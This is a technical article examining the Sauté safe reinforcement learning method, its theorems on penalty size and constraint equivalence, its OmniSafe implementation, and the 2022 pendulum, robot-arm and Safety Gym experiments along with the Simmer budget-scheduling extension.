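In practice, Sootla and colleagues also divide the safety state and the costs by the budget d, so the state starts at 1 and follows the rule z′ = (z − c/d)/γₛ. This doesn't change the theory, but it keeps the neural network's input at a similar scale whether the budget is 10 or 1,000.

The learning algorithm receives a single reward and one extra number in each observation, and it needs no special handling of the constraint. A typical Lagrangian algorithm also learns a second value function for the safety cost and adjusts a multiplier during training. This construction needs neither. Sootla and colleagues used it with three popular algorithms that learn by trial and error alone (trust region policy optimisation, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic) and with two that also learn a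 model of the environment. Their conference slides list the penalty size as the one new setting to tune.

The wrapper has to measure the safety cost at every step, but it does not need a formula for that cost or any knowledge of how the task responds to actions. The measurements must continue after training because the policy takes z as an input, and z has to be kept up to date. A policy trained with the Lagrangian method can run without a cost sensor.

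OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a version of the wrapper that follows the same steps but keeps the task reward only if z is strictly greater than 0, so spending exactly the budget counts as a violation. This hardly matters when costs vary continuously, but in the three-step example the first cost would bring z to exactly 0, and the penalty would apply from then on. With a large enough penalty, the best policy would never go fast, and its value would be 3 instead of 6.5. Setting the budget to 1.5 would restore the intended problem.

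OmniSafe also does not allow this wrapper to be combined with automatic rescaling of rewards or costs, a common aid to training. This is probably because the budget and the penalty are in the original units, so rescaling would silently alter both. Rescaling the rest of the observation is harmless, and OmniSafe allows it, adding z afterwards.

### One policy for many budgets

If z is not divided by the budget, the budget d appears in the Sauté MDP only as the starting value of z. The transitions, the reshaped reward and the optimal value function V(s, z) are the same for every budget, so changing the budget means starting from a different state of the same problem. In the table for the three-step example, the bottom row gives the value for a budget of 0 as well as for a budget of 1. Extending the table to the right would give 8.5 for a budget of 2 and 9 for a budget of 3, which lets the agent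 always go fast.

Backward induction covers every value of z, but a learning algorithm performs well only in situations it has encountered in training. If every episode starts with a budget of 60 and there is no discounting, the agent never encounters a remaining budget of 80. It may encounter a remaining budget of 40, but mostly late in an episode, whereas a policy for a budget of 40 must work with that amount from the start. Sootla and colleagues therefore tried two approaches. In one, they trained policies with a starting budget of 60 and then set the initial z to 40 or 80. In the other, they drew the starting budget at random between 5 and 100 in each training episode.

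In the second approach, the wrapper has to divide costs by one fixed reference amount, so that a smaller budget gives a smaller starting z. If it divided each episode's costs by that episode's own budget, z would always start at 1 and the policy could not distinguish a budget of 5 from a budget of 100.

Training can also begin with a strict starting budget and raise it towards the intended one. Sootla and colleagues call this method Simmer and use it for safe exploration. They had noticed that agents trained with lower budgets usually had smaller spikes in safety cost early in training, and suspected that such agents quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe. On a set of navigation tasks, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

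A fixed schedule cannot adjust when the agent starts overspending, so they also designed two automatic versions. One adjusts the budget with an industrial-style controller, much as Stooke and colleagues adjusted the Lagrange multiplier. The other uses a small learning agent that chooses after each round of training whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. In both, the policy takes the budget as an input, which lets each stage of training build on the last.

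### What discounting does to the safety state

When the safety discount γₛ is below 1 and the agent incurs no cost, the remaining budget z grows because each step divides it by γₛ. At a discount of 0.99, a budget of 30 becomes 30/0.99²⁰⁰, or about 224, after 200 steps.

The growth is correct because a cost at step 200 counts for only about 13 per cent of its size, so an untouched budget of 30 can cover a cost of 224 at that point. The unspent budget grows by about 1 per cent per step. If an agent incurs a cost of 0.3 at every step, it uses up only this growth, and z stays at 30 forever. Its undiscounted cost is 60 after 200 steps, twice the nominal budget, and 600 after 2,000 steps. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether later harm matters less, and it is hard to see why it would for a robot that damages its surroundings.

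Overspending grows at the same rate. If z is negative, subtracting a cost and dividing by γₛ makes it more negative, so the agent can never return to a nonnegative budget by waiting.

The growth of z also affects the input to the neural network. Dividing z by the budget keeps it between 0 and 1 only without discounting and while the agent has not overspent, although Sootla and colleagues write that it always does. At a discount of 0.99, the rescaled z can reach about 7.5 after 200 steps, and it has no upper limit in a task that never ends.

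In all their experiments with the Sauté method, Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount to 1, even though their formal definition requires it to be below 1. The definition covers endless tasks, where an undiscounted total could be infinite, but the experiments used episodes of limited length. With a discount of 1, z is simply the unspent budget, and a limit of 30 means a total cost of at most 30, regardless of when the costs occur.

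OmniSafe instead converts a plain budget into a discounted one. For an episode of T steps, it multiplies the budget by (1 − γₛᵀ)/((1 − γₛ)·T), the average discount weight over the episode. A budget of 30 over 200 steps at a discount of 0.99 becomes about 13. The conversion is exact if the agent incurs the same cost at every step. Otherwise, the total cost allowed depends heavily on when the agent incurs it. A cost of 14 at the first step exceeds the converted budget, while an agent that has incurred no cost before the last step can incur about 96 there without exceeding it. The formula also divides by zero when γₛ is exactly 1, so this implementation cannot use the setting from the original experiments without a code change.

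## When the reshaped problem has the same solutions as the original

Removing a constraint is useful only if solving the new problem also solves the original. Sootla and colleagues prove three theorems about this: one for tasks without randomness, one for the finite penalties that learning algorithms need, and one for an infinite penalty. In each case, they recover the problem with the almost-sure constraint.

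### The three theorems

In a deterministic task, the state and action determine both the next state and the safety cost. For such tasks, Sootla and colleagues show that the constrained problem has the same optimal policies as two unconstrained problems. The first is a Lagrangian problem in which each policy faces the multiplier λ that is worst for it. The second is the reshaped problem with an infinite penalty. A policy within the budget scores its task reward in all three problems, because its worst multiplier is zero and it never incurs the penalty. A policy over the budget is not allowed in the constrained problem and scores −∞ in the other two.

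Giving each policy its own multiplier matters because a shared multiplier can fail to select the best policy within the budget. Suppose an agent has three policies with rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and safety costs of 0, 1 and 2, and the budget is 1. The second policy is the best within the budget. With a shared multiplier λ, the policies score 0, 1 − λ and 10 − 2λ. The second beats the first only if λ is below 1 and beats the third only if λ is above 9, so no shared multiplier selects it. The reshaped reward does select it, because its penalty is not proportional to the safety cost.

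The theorem also needs two conditions that its statement omits. First, at least one policy must stay within the budget. Otherwise, every policy scores −∞ in the unconstrained problems and counts as optimal there, while the constrained problem has no solution. Second, policies must be deterministic, because the expected-cost and almost-sure constraints can differ if the agent randomises.

The theorem for finite penalties allows random transitions. It assumes that the reshaped reward is bounded and upper semicontinuous, the set of actions is compact and the transitions are weakly continuous. (The next part explains these terms.) Under these assumptions, the Bellman equation holds for every finite n, and some optimal policy depends only on the state s and the remaining budget z. As n grows, the optimal value never rises, because a larger penalty never raises any policy's score, and it converges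 to the optimal value for an infinite penalty. In the three-step example, with the penalty applied as soon as a step leaves z below zero, the optimal value is 6.875 at n = 0. It reaches 6.5, the correct almost-sure value, at n = 1 and stays there for larger n.

Sootla and colleagues derive this theorem from results in *Discrete-Time Markov Control Processes with Discounted Unbounded Costs* (Hernandez-Lerma and Munoz de Ozak, 1992), which approximates a problem with unbounded costs by a series of problems with bounded costs.

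For an infinite penalty, the theorem starts from a policy π that is optimal for the reshaped problem and has a finite value. It concludes that π is also optimal for the almost-sure problem. The proof takes two steps:

1. Since π has a finite value, it overspends with probability zero.
2. Let π′ be any other policy that meets the almost-sure constraint. Neither policy ever incurs the penalty, so for both of them the reshaped total equals the task total. Since π has the highest reshaped total, π′ cannot have a higher task total.

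Conversely, by the same reasoning, if the almost-sure problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy is also optimal for the reshaped problem. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* gives a matching result for fixed-length episodes with a constraint on every trajectory the policy can produce.

The reshaped problem is still not equivalent to the textbook constrained MDP. A policy that never overspends meets the expected-cost constraint, but it can earn less than the best policy under that constraint (6.5 rather than 7 in the three-step example). Choosing a smaller penalty doesn't reliably close the gap. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can either stay put for no reward or collect a reward and then fail. The constraint allows it to take the risky option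 one time in ten. The agent always takes that option if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 all policies tie, so no penalty singles out the policy that takes the risky option one time in ten.

### What goes wrong without each condition

The construction assumes that safety costs are never negative, because otherwise an agent could exceed the budget and later get back within it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* treats this assumption as harmless, since one can add a constant to every cost and raise the budget to match. That works if all episodes have the same length, but it can fail if lengths vary. For example, suppose the budget is 1 and an episode has costs of 2 and then −1. Adding 1 to each cost gives 3 and 0, and the budget for two steps becomes 3, so the episode is still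 within budget, as it should be. But if the episode could end after the first step, its total cost of 2 would exceed the original budget, while its shifted cost of 3 would still be within the new one.

Random tasks also need a feasible policy, meaning one that stays within the budget with probability one. If every policy has some chance of overspending, they all score −∞ under an infinite penalty, and the reshaped problem does not rank a careful policy above a reckless one. This restriction is serious because it can exclude tasks with Gaussian transitions, which Sootla and colleagues mention as satisfying their continuity condition. If Gaussian noise affects every coordinate of the state, the agent can land anywhere at any step, including inside a hazard. Unless the episode is too short to use up the budget, no policy is then feasible, and the theorem for infinite penalties does not apply.

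A finite penalty still gives an answer in such tasks, but the answer depends on n, which sets the rate at which the agent trades reward against overspending. For these tasks, Massiani and colleagues recommend a constraint that allows some risk. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) instead redefine a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which makes sense even when that probability cannot be zero.

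If the action set is compact, any sequence of ever better actions has a limit point in the set. A finite set of actions is compact, and so is the range of motor commands from −1 to 1 with both ends included. Without compactness, the optimal values for finite penalties can converge to the wrong number as the penalty grows. Suppose an agent makes one decision. It can do nothing and earn 0, or pick a positive whole number k, earn 1 and overspend its safety budget with probability 1/k. With a penalty of n for overspending, picking k scores 1 − n/k, which approaches 1 as k grows, so the best attainable value is 1 for every finite n. With an infinite penalty, every k scores −∞ and the optimal value is 0. Adding a limiting action that earns 1 without risk would make the set compact and raise the value for an infinite penalty to 1.

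Upper semicontinuity requires the reward, wherever it jumps, to take the higher of the values it approaches. The reshaped reward jumps at z = 0, so it satisfies the condition if an agent with exactly zero budget left still receives the task reward and the penalty is worse than any task reward. The rule z ≥ 0 gives the agent the task reward at that point, but the strict rule z > 0 in OmniSafe does not. Suppose an agent with a budget of 1 chooses a cost between 0 and 1 and earns a reward equal to that cost. Under the first rule, it should choose a cost of exactly 1. Under the strict rule, a cost of 1 incurs the penalty, and any lower cost can be improved by raising it slightly, so no choice is optimal.

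Weak continuity means that a small change in the state, budget or action only slightly changes the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state. Here the next state includes the new budget z′ = (z − c)/γₛ, which has no noise of its own. The condition therefore fails if the safety cost c jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. Two robots with the same budget on opposite sides of that edge would have new budgets that differ by 1/γₛ, however close together they were. Gaussian noise in the robot's movement does not change this.

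Such jumps are common, including in the tasks that Sootla and colleagues used. In their two pendulum tasks, the cost falls smoothly to zero at the ends of the unsafe range of angles. In their robot-arm task, the cost jumps from 0 to 75 at the edge of the unsafe region, and their navigation tasks add a cost at every step inside a marked area. Their continuity condition therefore does not hold in the robot-arm and navigation tasks, although they describe their assumptions as mild.

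The agent may have no exactly optimal policy. Suppose a robot has no safety budget and earns more the closer it parks to a hazard. If parking at the hazard's edge incurs a safety cost, there is no closest safe position, though the robot can get as near to the best value as it likes. If the edge has no safety cost, the robot should park there. In general, a jump in the safety cost does not rule out an optimal policy if the cost takes its lower value at the jump, because more budget never makes an agent worse off. Noise can also help. *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk, 2012) describes an alternative condition called setwise continuity, which requires the probabilities of next states to change gradually with the action, but not with the state. A robot with smooth random movement can satisfy this condition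 if the safety cost depends only on its current position.

Sootla and colleagues prove the infinite-penalty case without using continuity. They assume that an optimal policy exists. The conditions on actions, rewards and transitions matter for whether such a policy exists and whether finite penalties lead towards it.

### Values may converge before policies become safe

With an infinite penalty the reward is no longer bounded, and Sootla and colleagues write that they cannot generally claim that the limiting value satisfies the Bellman equation. Hernandez-Lerma and Munoz de Ozak, whom they cite, assume that from every state some policy has a finite expected cost. That assumption fails here because, with an infinite penalty, no policy has a finite expected cost once the agent has overspent.

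The caveat seems more cautious than necessary. From the start, *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and Lewis, 2015) allows infinite costs to mark forbidden choices, and the Bellman equation still holds. *Exact Dynamic Programming for Positive Systems with Linear Optimal Cost* (2023) also uses infinite costs to encode constraints. In terms of rewards, the equation needs an upper limit but no lower one.

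The equation has only one bounded solution when n is finite and the discount factor is below 1. When the penalty is infinite, a value of −∞ in every state is also a solution, because adding any reward to −∞ gives −∞. *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2017) cites such extra solutions as one reason value iteration, which applies the equation repeatedly to an initial guess, may not reach the optimum. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (2015) describes compactness conditions under which value iteration converges to the optimum from suitable initial guesses.

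A more practical difficulty is that convergence of values does not make any particular policy safe. Suppose an agent makes one decision, choosing a probability e of overspending anywhere from 0 to 1. It earns √e in any case and loses n if it overspends, so its expected score is

√e − n·e

The best choice is e = 1/(4n²), which scores 1/(4n). As n grows, this score approaches 0, the value of the only safe choice. All the theorem's conditions hold, and the values converge as it guarantees. But for every finite n, the optimal policy has a positive probability of overspending, so it violates the almost-sure constraint.

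The risk 1/(4n²) tends to zero as n grows, so the policies do improve. This is typical. With compact actions, if the optimal actions in a given state approach a limit as n grows, that limit is optimal for an infinite penalty, provided the state's value is finite. Convergence of optimal actions needs its own proof, and Feinberg and Lewis, for instance, treat it separately from convergence of values when episodes become longer or the discount approaches 1. Sootla and colleagues concede that in "some specific settings" the policy for a large n may be a poor approximation.

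### How large the penalty must be

The three-step example shows what determines the size of n. Let e be the probability that going fast incurs a cost of 1. As before, going fast earns 3, going slow earns 1 and the budget is 1. Each step that ends with the budget overspent earns −n instead of its reward.

Consider the last step when the agent has no budget left. Going slow earns 1. Going fast earns 3 with probability 1 − e and −n with probability e. For the agent to go slow, n must satisfy

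1 > 3·(1 − e) − e·n

which rearranges to

n > 2/e − 3

Earlier steps need a smaller penalty because an agent that overspends early incurs the penalty at every remaining step too. With two steps left and no budget, the agent goes slow if n is above 1/e − 2, which never exceeds the last step's threshold of 2/e − 3. With a budget of 1 left, a single step cannot overspend. The whole problem therefore needs the same penalty as the last step.

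| Chance of a cost when going fast (e) | n must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 17 |
| 1/100 | 197 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,997 |

A rare violation needs a larger penalty than a frequent one because the penalty has to outweigh the extra reward on average. If a risky action earns extra reward g and exceeds the safety budget with probability e, the penalty must be roughly g/e.

Too small a penalty can be hard to notice. At e = 1/100, a penalty of 100 is too small, even though it is much larger than the rewards of 1 and 3. The agent does go slow at the second step if it has already incurred a cost. At the last step, however, going fast with no budget left scores 2.97 − 1 = 1.97 on average, against 1 for going slow, so the agent goes fast. It overspends in about one episode in 5,000, which a test of a few hundred episodes would probably miss.

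If an episode has a fixed length and there are finitely many actions and reachable values of s and z, the unsafe deterministic policies have a smallest probability of overspending, so some finite n is large enough. If violation probabilities can be arbitrarily small, no finite n is exact. For example, suppose the agent has an endless series of fast actions that all earn 3 and incur a cost with probability 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on. For any finite n, some action in the series is so unlikely to incur a cost that the agent does better by taking it, even when the budget is gone. An agent that can choose any speed in a continuous range may have the same problem, as the √e example shows.

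Without randomness, the probability of overspending under a deterministic policy is either 0 or 1, so this problem does not arise. Massiani and colleagues prove that in deterministic tasks a finite penalty is enough, and that any larger one also works. They start from the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. In the augmented problem, failure means a negative z, and the kernel contains every combination of state and budget from which the agent can stay within its limit.

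They also assume an upper bound T on the number of steps between leaving the kernel and failing. Their formula for the required penalty contains a factor of 1/γᵀ, because the agent discounts future penalties. For example, an electric car with a fixed supply of energy is bound to run out once it passes the last point from which it could reach a charger, but perhaps not for another 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for only about half a per cent of its size, so it must be about 190 times as large as an immediate one to have the same effect. The required size depends on the delay between the fatal decision and the penalty, regardless of when in the episode the decision comes.

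The task reward also affects the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that could crash or drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was for reaching the right orbit, any positive penalty was enough. They then gave a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was near the right distance, regardless of its speed. This also rewarded some states from which failure was inevitable, and the required penalty rose to 111.

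They expect their result to extend to random dynamics but do not prove it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues do give a formula for random tasks, in a setting without discounting where every episode ends in a safe or an unsafe final state. It uses two properties of the task. The diameter D is the longest expected time to reach a final state under any policy that is sure to reach one. To find the controllability C, take any two such policies and find the state from which their chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. With task rewards between R_min and R_max, the required penalty is

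(R_max − R_min) · D/C

The required penalty is the larger of −R_min and the value given by the formula. It grows without limit as the difference between the two most similar policies shrinks towards zero, which matches the three-step example. For the last step of that example, D is 1 and C is e, so the formula gives 2/e. A penalty of 2/e − 3 is enough here, because an agent that overspends also loses the reward of 3. The threshold is therefore slightly higher than necessary in this case, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe it as exact.

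C and D are rarely known in practice, so their learning algorithm estimates the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has seen or predicted. The estimate leaves out C, which equals 1 only in deterministic tasks. They argue that the estimate will keep growing whenever the agent accidentally enters an unsafe state. This helps little with violations that hardly ever occur in training, and those violations need the largest penalties.

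A very large n can slow both planning and learning. The effect on exact planning is modest. With a discount factor of 0.99, the standard error bound implies about 230 more rounds of value iteration for each tenfold increase in n. Learning from experience is more sensitive. In a small grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough.

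### Overspending at the last step

The proof for an infinite penalty assumes that overspending always leads to a penalty. As the three-step example showed, this fails in episodes of fixed length if the formula is taken literally, because the formula never checks the budget after the last cost. A finite value then means only that the agent had not overspent before the last step. Raising n does not help, because with the late check, an agent with no budget left goes fast at the third step for every n. At the second step, it goes slow if n exceeds 2/e − 3, the same threshold as before.

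The loophole is larger in tasks that can end early. If the costly event itself ends the episode, as when a robot falls down a hole, the robot never receives the penalty, no matter how early it falls. The same is true if it cuts through a hazard on the step that reaches its goal. The unpenalized excess is at most the cost of one step. This hardly matters if the budget covers hundreds of small costs, but it defeats the purpose of the constraint if a single violation is a disaster.

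With the penalty tied to the next safety state instead, the reshaped reward is

r̃(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z′ ≥ 0, and −n if z′ < 0

Because s, z and a determine z′, this is still an ordinary reward on the augmented state. If the cost is random, the expected reward is the average over the possible outcomes, as in the derivation of 2/e − 3. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* applies its penalty this way, comparing the limit with the accumulated cost including the current step. A designer could also keep the original formula and add a final step at which the agent only incurs any outstanding penalty. With discounting, though, the penalty would come one step late, so n would have to be larger by a factor of up to 1/γ.

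## What the experiments of 2022 showed

The theorems do not guarantee that a learning algorithm with a finite penalty will find a policy that stays within its safety budget. Sootla and colleagues tested whether algorithms do so on four kinds of simulated task. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, or 25 for one of the two model-based methods. They measured the task reward without penalties and plotted the full spread of safety costs, because an average would hide the occasional episode that exceeds the budget, which an almost-sure constraint forbids.

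### The pendulum tasks

In the simplest task, the agent swings a hanging pendulum upright. It earns a reward of up to 1 per step, with the highest reward for holding still at the top. It incurs a safety cost at angles between −25° and 75°, peaking at 1 per step at 25°. The upright position is within this range and has a safety cost of 0.5 per step, so the budget of 30 allows only 60 steps at the top.

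With the wrapper, proximal policy optimisation, trust region policy optimisation and soft actor-critic all stayed within the safety budget in every evaluated episode. Their Lagrangian versions and constrained policy optimisation exceeded it in some episodes. Soft actor-critic gave the best overall results with the wrapper, while trust region policy optimisation had the smallest gap in reward between its wrapped and Lagrangian versions. The two model-based algorithms also stayed within the budget but lost some reward.

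The double pendulum task uses the same safety cost for the first of two linked poles, which the agent has to balance for up to 200 steps. Holding that pole exactly upright uses up a budget of 40 in about 80 steps, so the agent can hardly earn reward without incurring safety costs. Constrained policy optimisation and the Lagrangian method both met the constraint on average by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Their costs therefore varied widely, and some of their episodes looked like those of an agent with no constraint. The wrapped algorithm had the best overall results.

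Sootla and colleagues conclude that a policy that is safe on average can still be very unsafe, even when the task itself has no randomness. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since they varied four settings of the Lagrangian method and found nothing much better than the defaults.

### What 100 clean episodes can show

Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe "with probability one", which no finite test can establish. If a policy overspends with probability p, independently in each episode, it passes a test of 100 episodes with probability

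(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A policy that overspends in 3 per cent of episodes would pass the test about 5 per cent of the time, so a pass is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower than that. A pass is little evidence against rarer failures, because a policy that overspends once in 1,000 episodes passes nine times out of ten. The paper's introduction gives landing a plane as an example where a success rate of 0.99 may not be enough, yet a policy with exactly that rate would pass the test 37 per cent of the time.

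Pooling the five training runs gives 500 episodes, which lowers the bound from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent. But the pooled bound applies to the average of five different policies, and one of them could be worse. The model-based method has 25 episodes per policy, so its bound for a single policy is about 11 per cent. Lowering the bound below one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

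The test also covers only the sampled starting positions. In the single pendulum task, every episode began near the hanging position, so the results do not show how the policy would behave from other positions.

### The robot tasks

The other two tasks involve a robot arm that must avoid an unsafe region and a mobile robot that must reach a goal near a large hazard. The second comes from a modified version of Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks from OpenAI. Safety Gym usually places hazards at random, but Sootla and colleagues used a fixed hazard so that every episode could be completed safely. A designer cannot always ensure in advance, as they did, that the almost-sure problem has a solution.

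The experiments used two mobile robots, Point and Car, with a safety budget of 20. The table gives results from the training data, to match how Stooke and colleagues reported theirs. The controller-based multiplier builds on the method of Stooke and colleagues, and all the other methods build on trust region policy optimisation. The CVaR variant is designed to limit the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes.

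| Method | Point: reward | Point: mean cost | Point: 99th percentile | Car: reward | Car: mean cost | Car: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.89 | 16.18 | 55.08 | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Wrapper | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.93 | 17.92 | 58.04 | 2.91 | 16.75 | 73.00 |
| Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 55.05 | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64.07 |
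| Lagrangian with controller | 2.90 | 18.24 | 59.78 | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83.00 |
| CVaR variant | 2.90 | 0.93 | 33.02 | 2.72 | 1.02 | 39.00 |

The wrapper was much safer and lost only about 4 to 5 per cent of the unconstrained reward. However, the comparison is weak evidence against the Lagrangian methods, because Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the average cost of the unconstrained agent, which already averaged less than 20 with both robots. A constraint on the average therefore had almost no effect. The table mainly shows how different the two constraints are.

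The wrapper did not prevent every violation. With the Car robot, at least 99 per cent of episodes had no cost, but the mean cost was 0.22, so the remaining 1 per cent or less must have averaged at least 22, which is over the budget. The separate test episodes also included a few violations. In a few other test episodes, the robot avoided the hazard but did worse at its task, which lowered the average reward.

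Almost every episode used none of the safety budget, although the constraint allowed a cost of up to 20. Avoiding all cost may be the best policy if a detour around the hazard loses little reward. The result may also reflect the difficulty of choosing a penalty for this task, where the rewards at each step are close to zero. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that this made their method harder to use.

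In the robot-arm task, with a budget of 10, the wrapped algorithm's 99th-percentile cost was 9.12, while every other method's was above 10. Its reward was less than 1 per cent below the unconstrained agent's. It is hard to conclude much from these figures, however, because the Lagrangian methods had not converged. The costs are also hard to reconcile with the jump to 75 at the edge of the unsafe region.

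### Removing one part at a time

The construction has two parts, the safety state and the penalty, and Sootla and colleagues tried training without each of them. Without the penalty, the double pendulum agent behaved much like one with no constraint. This is expected, since the safety state is then an extra input that doesn't affect the reward.

Without the safety state, the agent became overcautious. Its safety costs fell far below the budget, and it earned much less reward. In the three-step example, the policy that does not track its costs is overcautious for the same reason. But in the single pendulum task, removing the safety state made little difference. Every episode started from nearly the same position, so the budget left at any moment was nearly the same across episodes, and the agent had little to gain from observing it. A test on such a task alone could wrongly suggest that the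 safety state is unnecessary.

The 2022 experiments also varied the penalty size n in the double pendulum task, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the safety budget is 40. The main experiments used n = 200.

| Penalty size (n) | Mean reward | Mean safety cost | 95th percentile of safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.87 | 37.56 | 39.68 |
| 10 | 71.68 | 38.38 | 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.29 | 37.71 | 39.69 |
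| 1,000 | 83.95 | 38.15 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 78.95 | 38.09 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 76.42 | 37.92 | 39.45 |

Even with n = 0, at least 95 per cent of episodes stayed within the budget, because an agent that exceeds it receives no reward for the rest of the episode. The differences in safety appear in the rare episodes beyond the 95th percentile, which the table omits. According to Sootla and colleagues, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some back. They attribute this to numerical problems in training, since such penalties are far larger than the rewards. A larger penalty cannot raise the optimal value of the reshaped problem, so the higher reward at n = 1,000 probably also comes from the training process.

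### Changing the budget after training

Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, but exceeded the budget in a few episodes. Policies trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within the budget more reliably. This is to be expected, since their training covered more combinations of state and remaining budget. The experiment did not test budgets below 5 or above 100.

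### Scheduling the budget during training

An agent that learns by trial and error usually has to exceed its safety budget before it can learn to avoid the penalty. Sootla and colleagues call violations during training a major problem that their method does not address. The problem matters whenever agents train on real equipment. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, counts the failures and costs that agents incur while learning.

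The same group responded with Simmer, a method that gradually raises the safety budget during training, which they presented at NeurIPS 2022 in *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*. For an almost-sure constraint, Simmer's two automatic versions set the next budget from the highest total cost of any episode in the last round.

The version with a controller also follows a timetable of reference budgets, one for each round k. Let eₖ be the reference budget minus the highest observed cost. The controller smooths this error and computes a change in the budget:

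wₖ = (1 − τ)·wₖ₋₁ + τ·eₖ

uₖ = K·wₖ + Kᵢ·(sum of recent w) + a correction for earlier clipping

The controller then limits uₖ to a fixed range and adds it to the current budget. The first term responds to the latest error and the second to errors that persist. When uₖ reaches its limit, the sum of errors could keep growing and leave the controller stuck there, so the correction pushes the sum back.

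In the pendulum test, Sootla and colleagues set K to 0.01, Kᵢ to 0.005 and τ to 0.995. If the reference budget is 30, the highest episode cost is 34 and there were no earlier errors, the controller lowers the budget by about 0.06, and by about 0.02 more in each further round with the same error. They chose such small values so that the controller would not overreact to individual violations.

The version with a learning agent needs no timetable. The agent moves up and down a list of permitted budgets and receives a reward for each move:

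| Highest cost in the last round | Lower the budget | Keep the budget | Raise the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Close to the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well below the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In the pendulum test, "close" meant within 1 unit. The agent estimates the long-term value of each move, then takes the move with the highest estimate 95 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. It needs to learn and forget quickly because it sets the budget for a policy that keeps changing.

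In the pendulum task, both versions began with a burst of violations, but after that fewer episodes exceeded the safety budget than with the original method. The controller did better than the other version, but it had the advantage of a schedule designed in advance. Sootla and colleagues see no way to eliminate the initial burst without further assumptions about the task.

Another experiment combined the safety state with an expected-cost constraint, keeping the Lagrange multiplier and leaving the reward unshaped. In the pendulum task, the Lagrangian method had difficulty converging without the safety state. With it, the average cost almost never exceeded the budget, and scheduling was unnecessary. By contrast, in the driving task of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, agents with a running total exceeded the budget slightly more often than those without one. The two results are compatible because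 a more stable average does not imply fewer individual episodes over the budget.

The largest test used six Safety Gym tasks with an expected-cost constraint and a final budget of 25. The scheduled method raised its budget from 10 to 25 on the fixed timetable, one step every 200 rounds. The comparison method used a fixed budget and the controller-based multiplier of Stooke and colleagues. Each cell below lists the scheduled method first.

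| Task | Final reward | Final mean cost | Cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 25.2 / 26.2 | 24.6 / 25.6 | 17.7 / 25.1 |
| Point, button | 10.4 / 10.5 | 24.4 / 24.0 | 18.3 / 25.6 |
| Point, push | 10.3 / 10.5 | 25.9 / 23.6 | 17.7 / 22.8 |
| Car, goal | 24.0 / 27.5 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 17.8 / 25.5 |
| Car, button | 1.9 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 18.1 / 25.5 |
| Car, push | 8.0 / 6.7 | 17.6 / 19.4 | 14.4 / 20.1 |

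Scheduling cut the total safety cost of training by 22 to 30 per cent, mostly because the agent had a smaller safety budget in the earlier stages. The budgets were 10, 15, 20 and 25 per 1,000-step Safety Gym episode, so a method that used exactly its budget at every stage would incur an average safety cost of about 17.5 per 1,000 steps. In five of the six tasks, the scheduled method came within 1 unit of that figure. It still ended with a policy for the full budget.

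The scheduled method's final policies were no safer overall. It had the lower final cost in only two tasks, and its reward was 13 per cent lower in the Car goal task. It also used the safety state and its own controller settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scheduling. Sootla and colleagues add that the method needs more training data because it in effect learns a series of policies.

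### Other approaches to training

Starting with a strict budget can also prevent learning altogether. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) studies agents that earn a reward only if they finish the task within budget. In one test, the agent makes 12 left-or-right choices, and only one of the 4,096 possible paths is within budget. An agent choosing at random would need about 4,096 attempts to succeed once, and until then it would have no reward to learn from.

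They therefore start with a loose budget and tighten it. Their rule picks the smallest budget, never below the intended one, at which the current policy still earns an average reward of at least 0.5. For trees with H choices, they prove that the number of attempts needed grows like H³ under a version of this rule, whereas training on the final budget takes about 2ᴴ attempts. However, the agent exceeds the intended budget for much of its training. Simmer avoids this by relying on the assumption that the agent can solve the task at every budget on its list, including the strictest.

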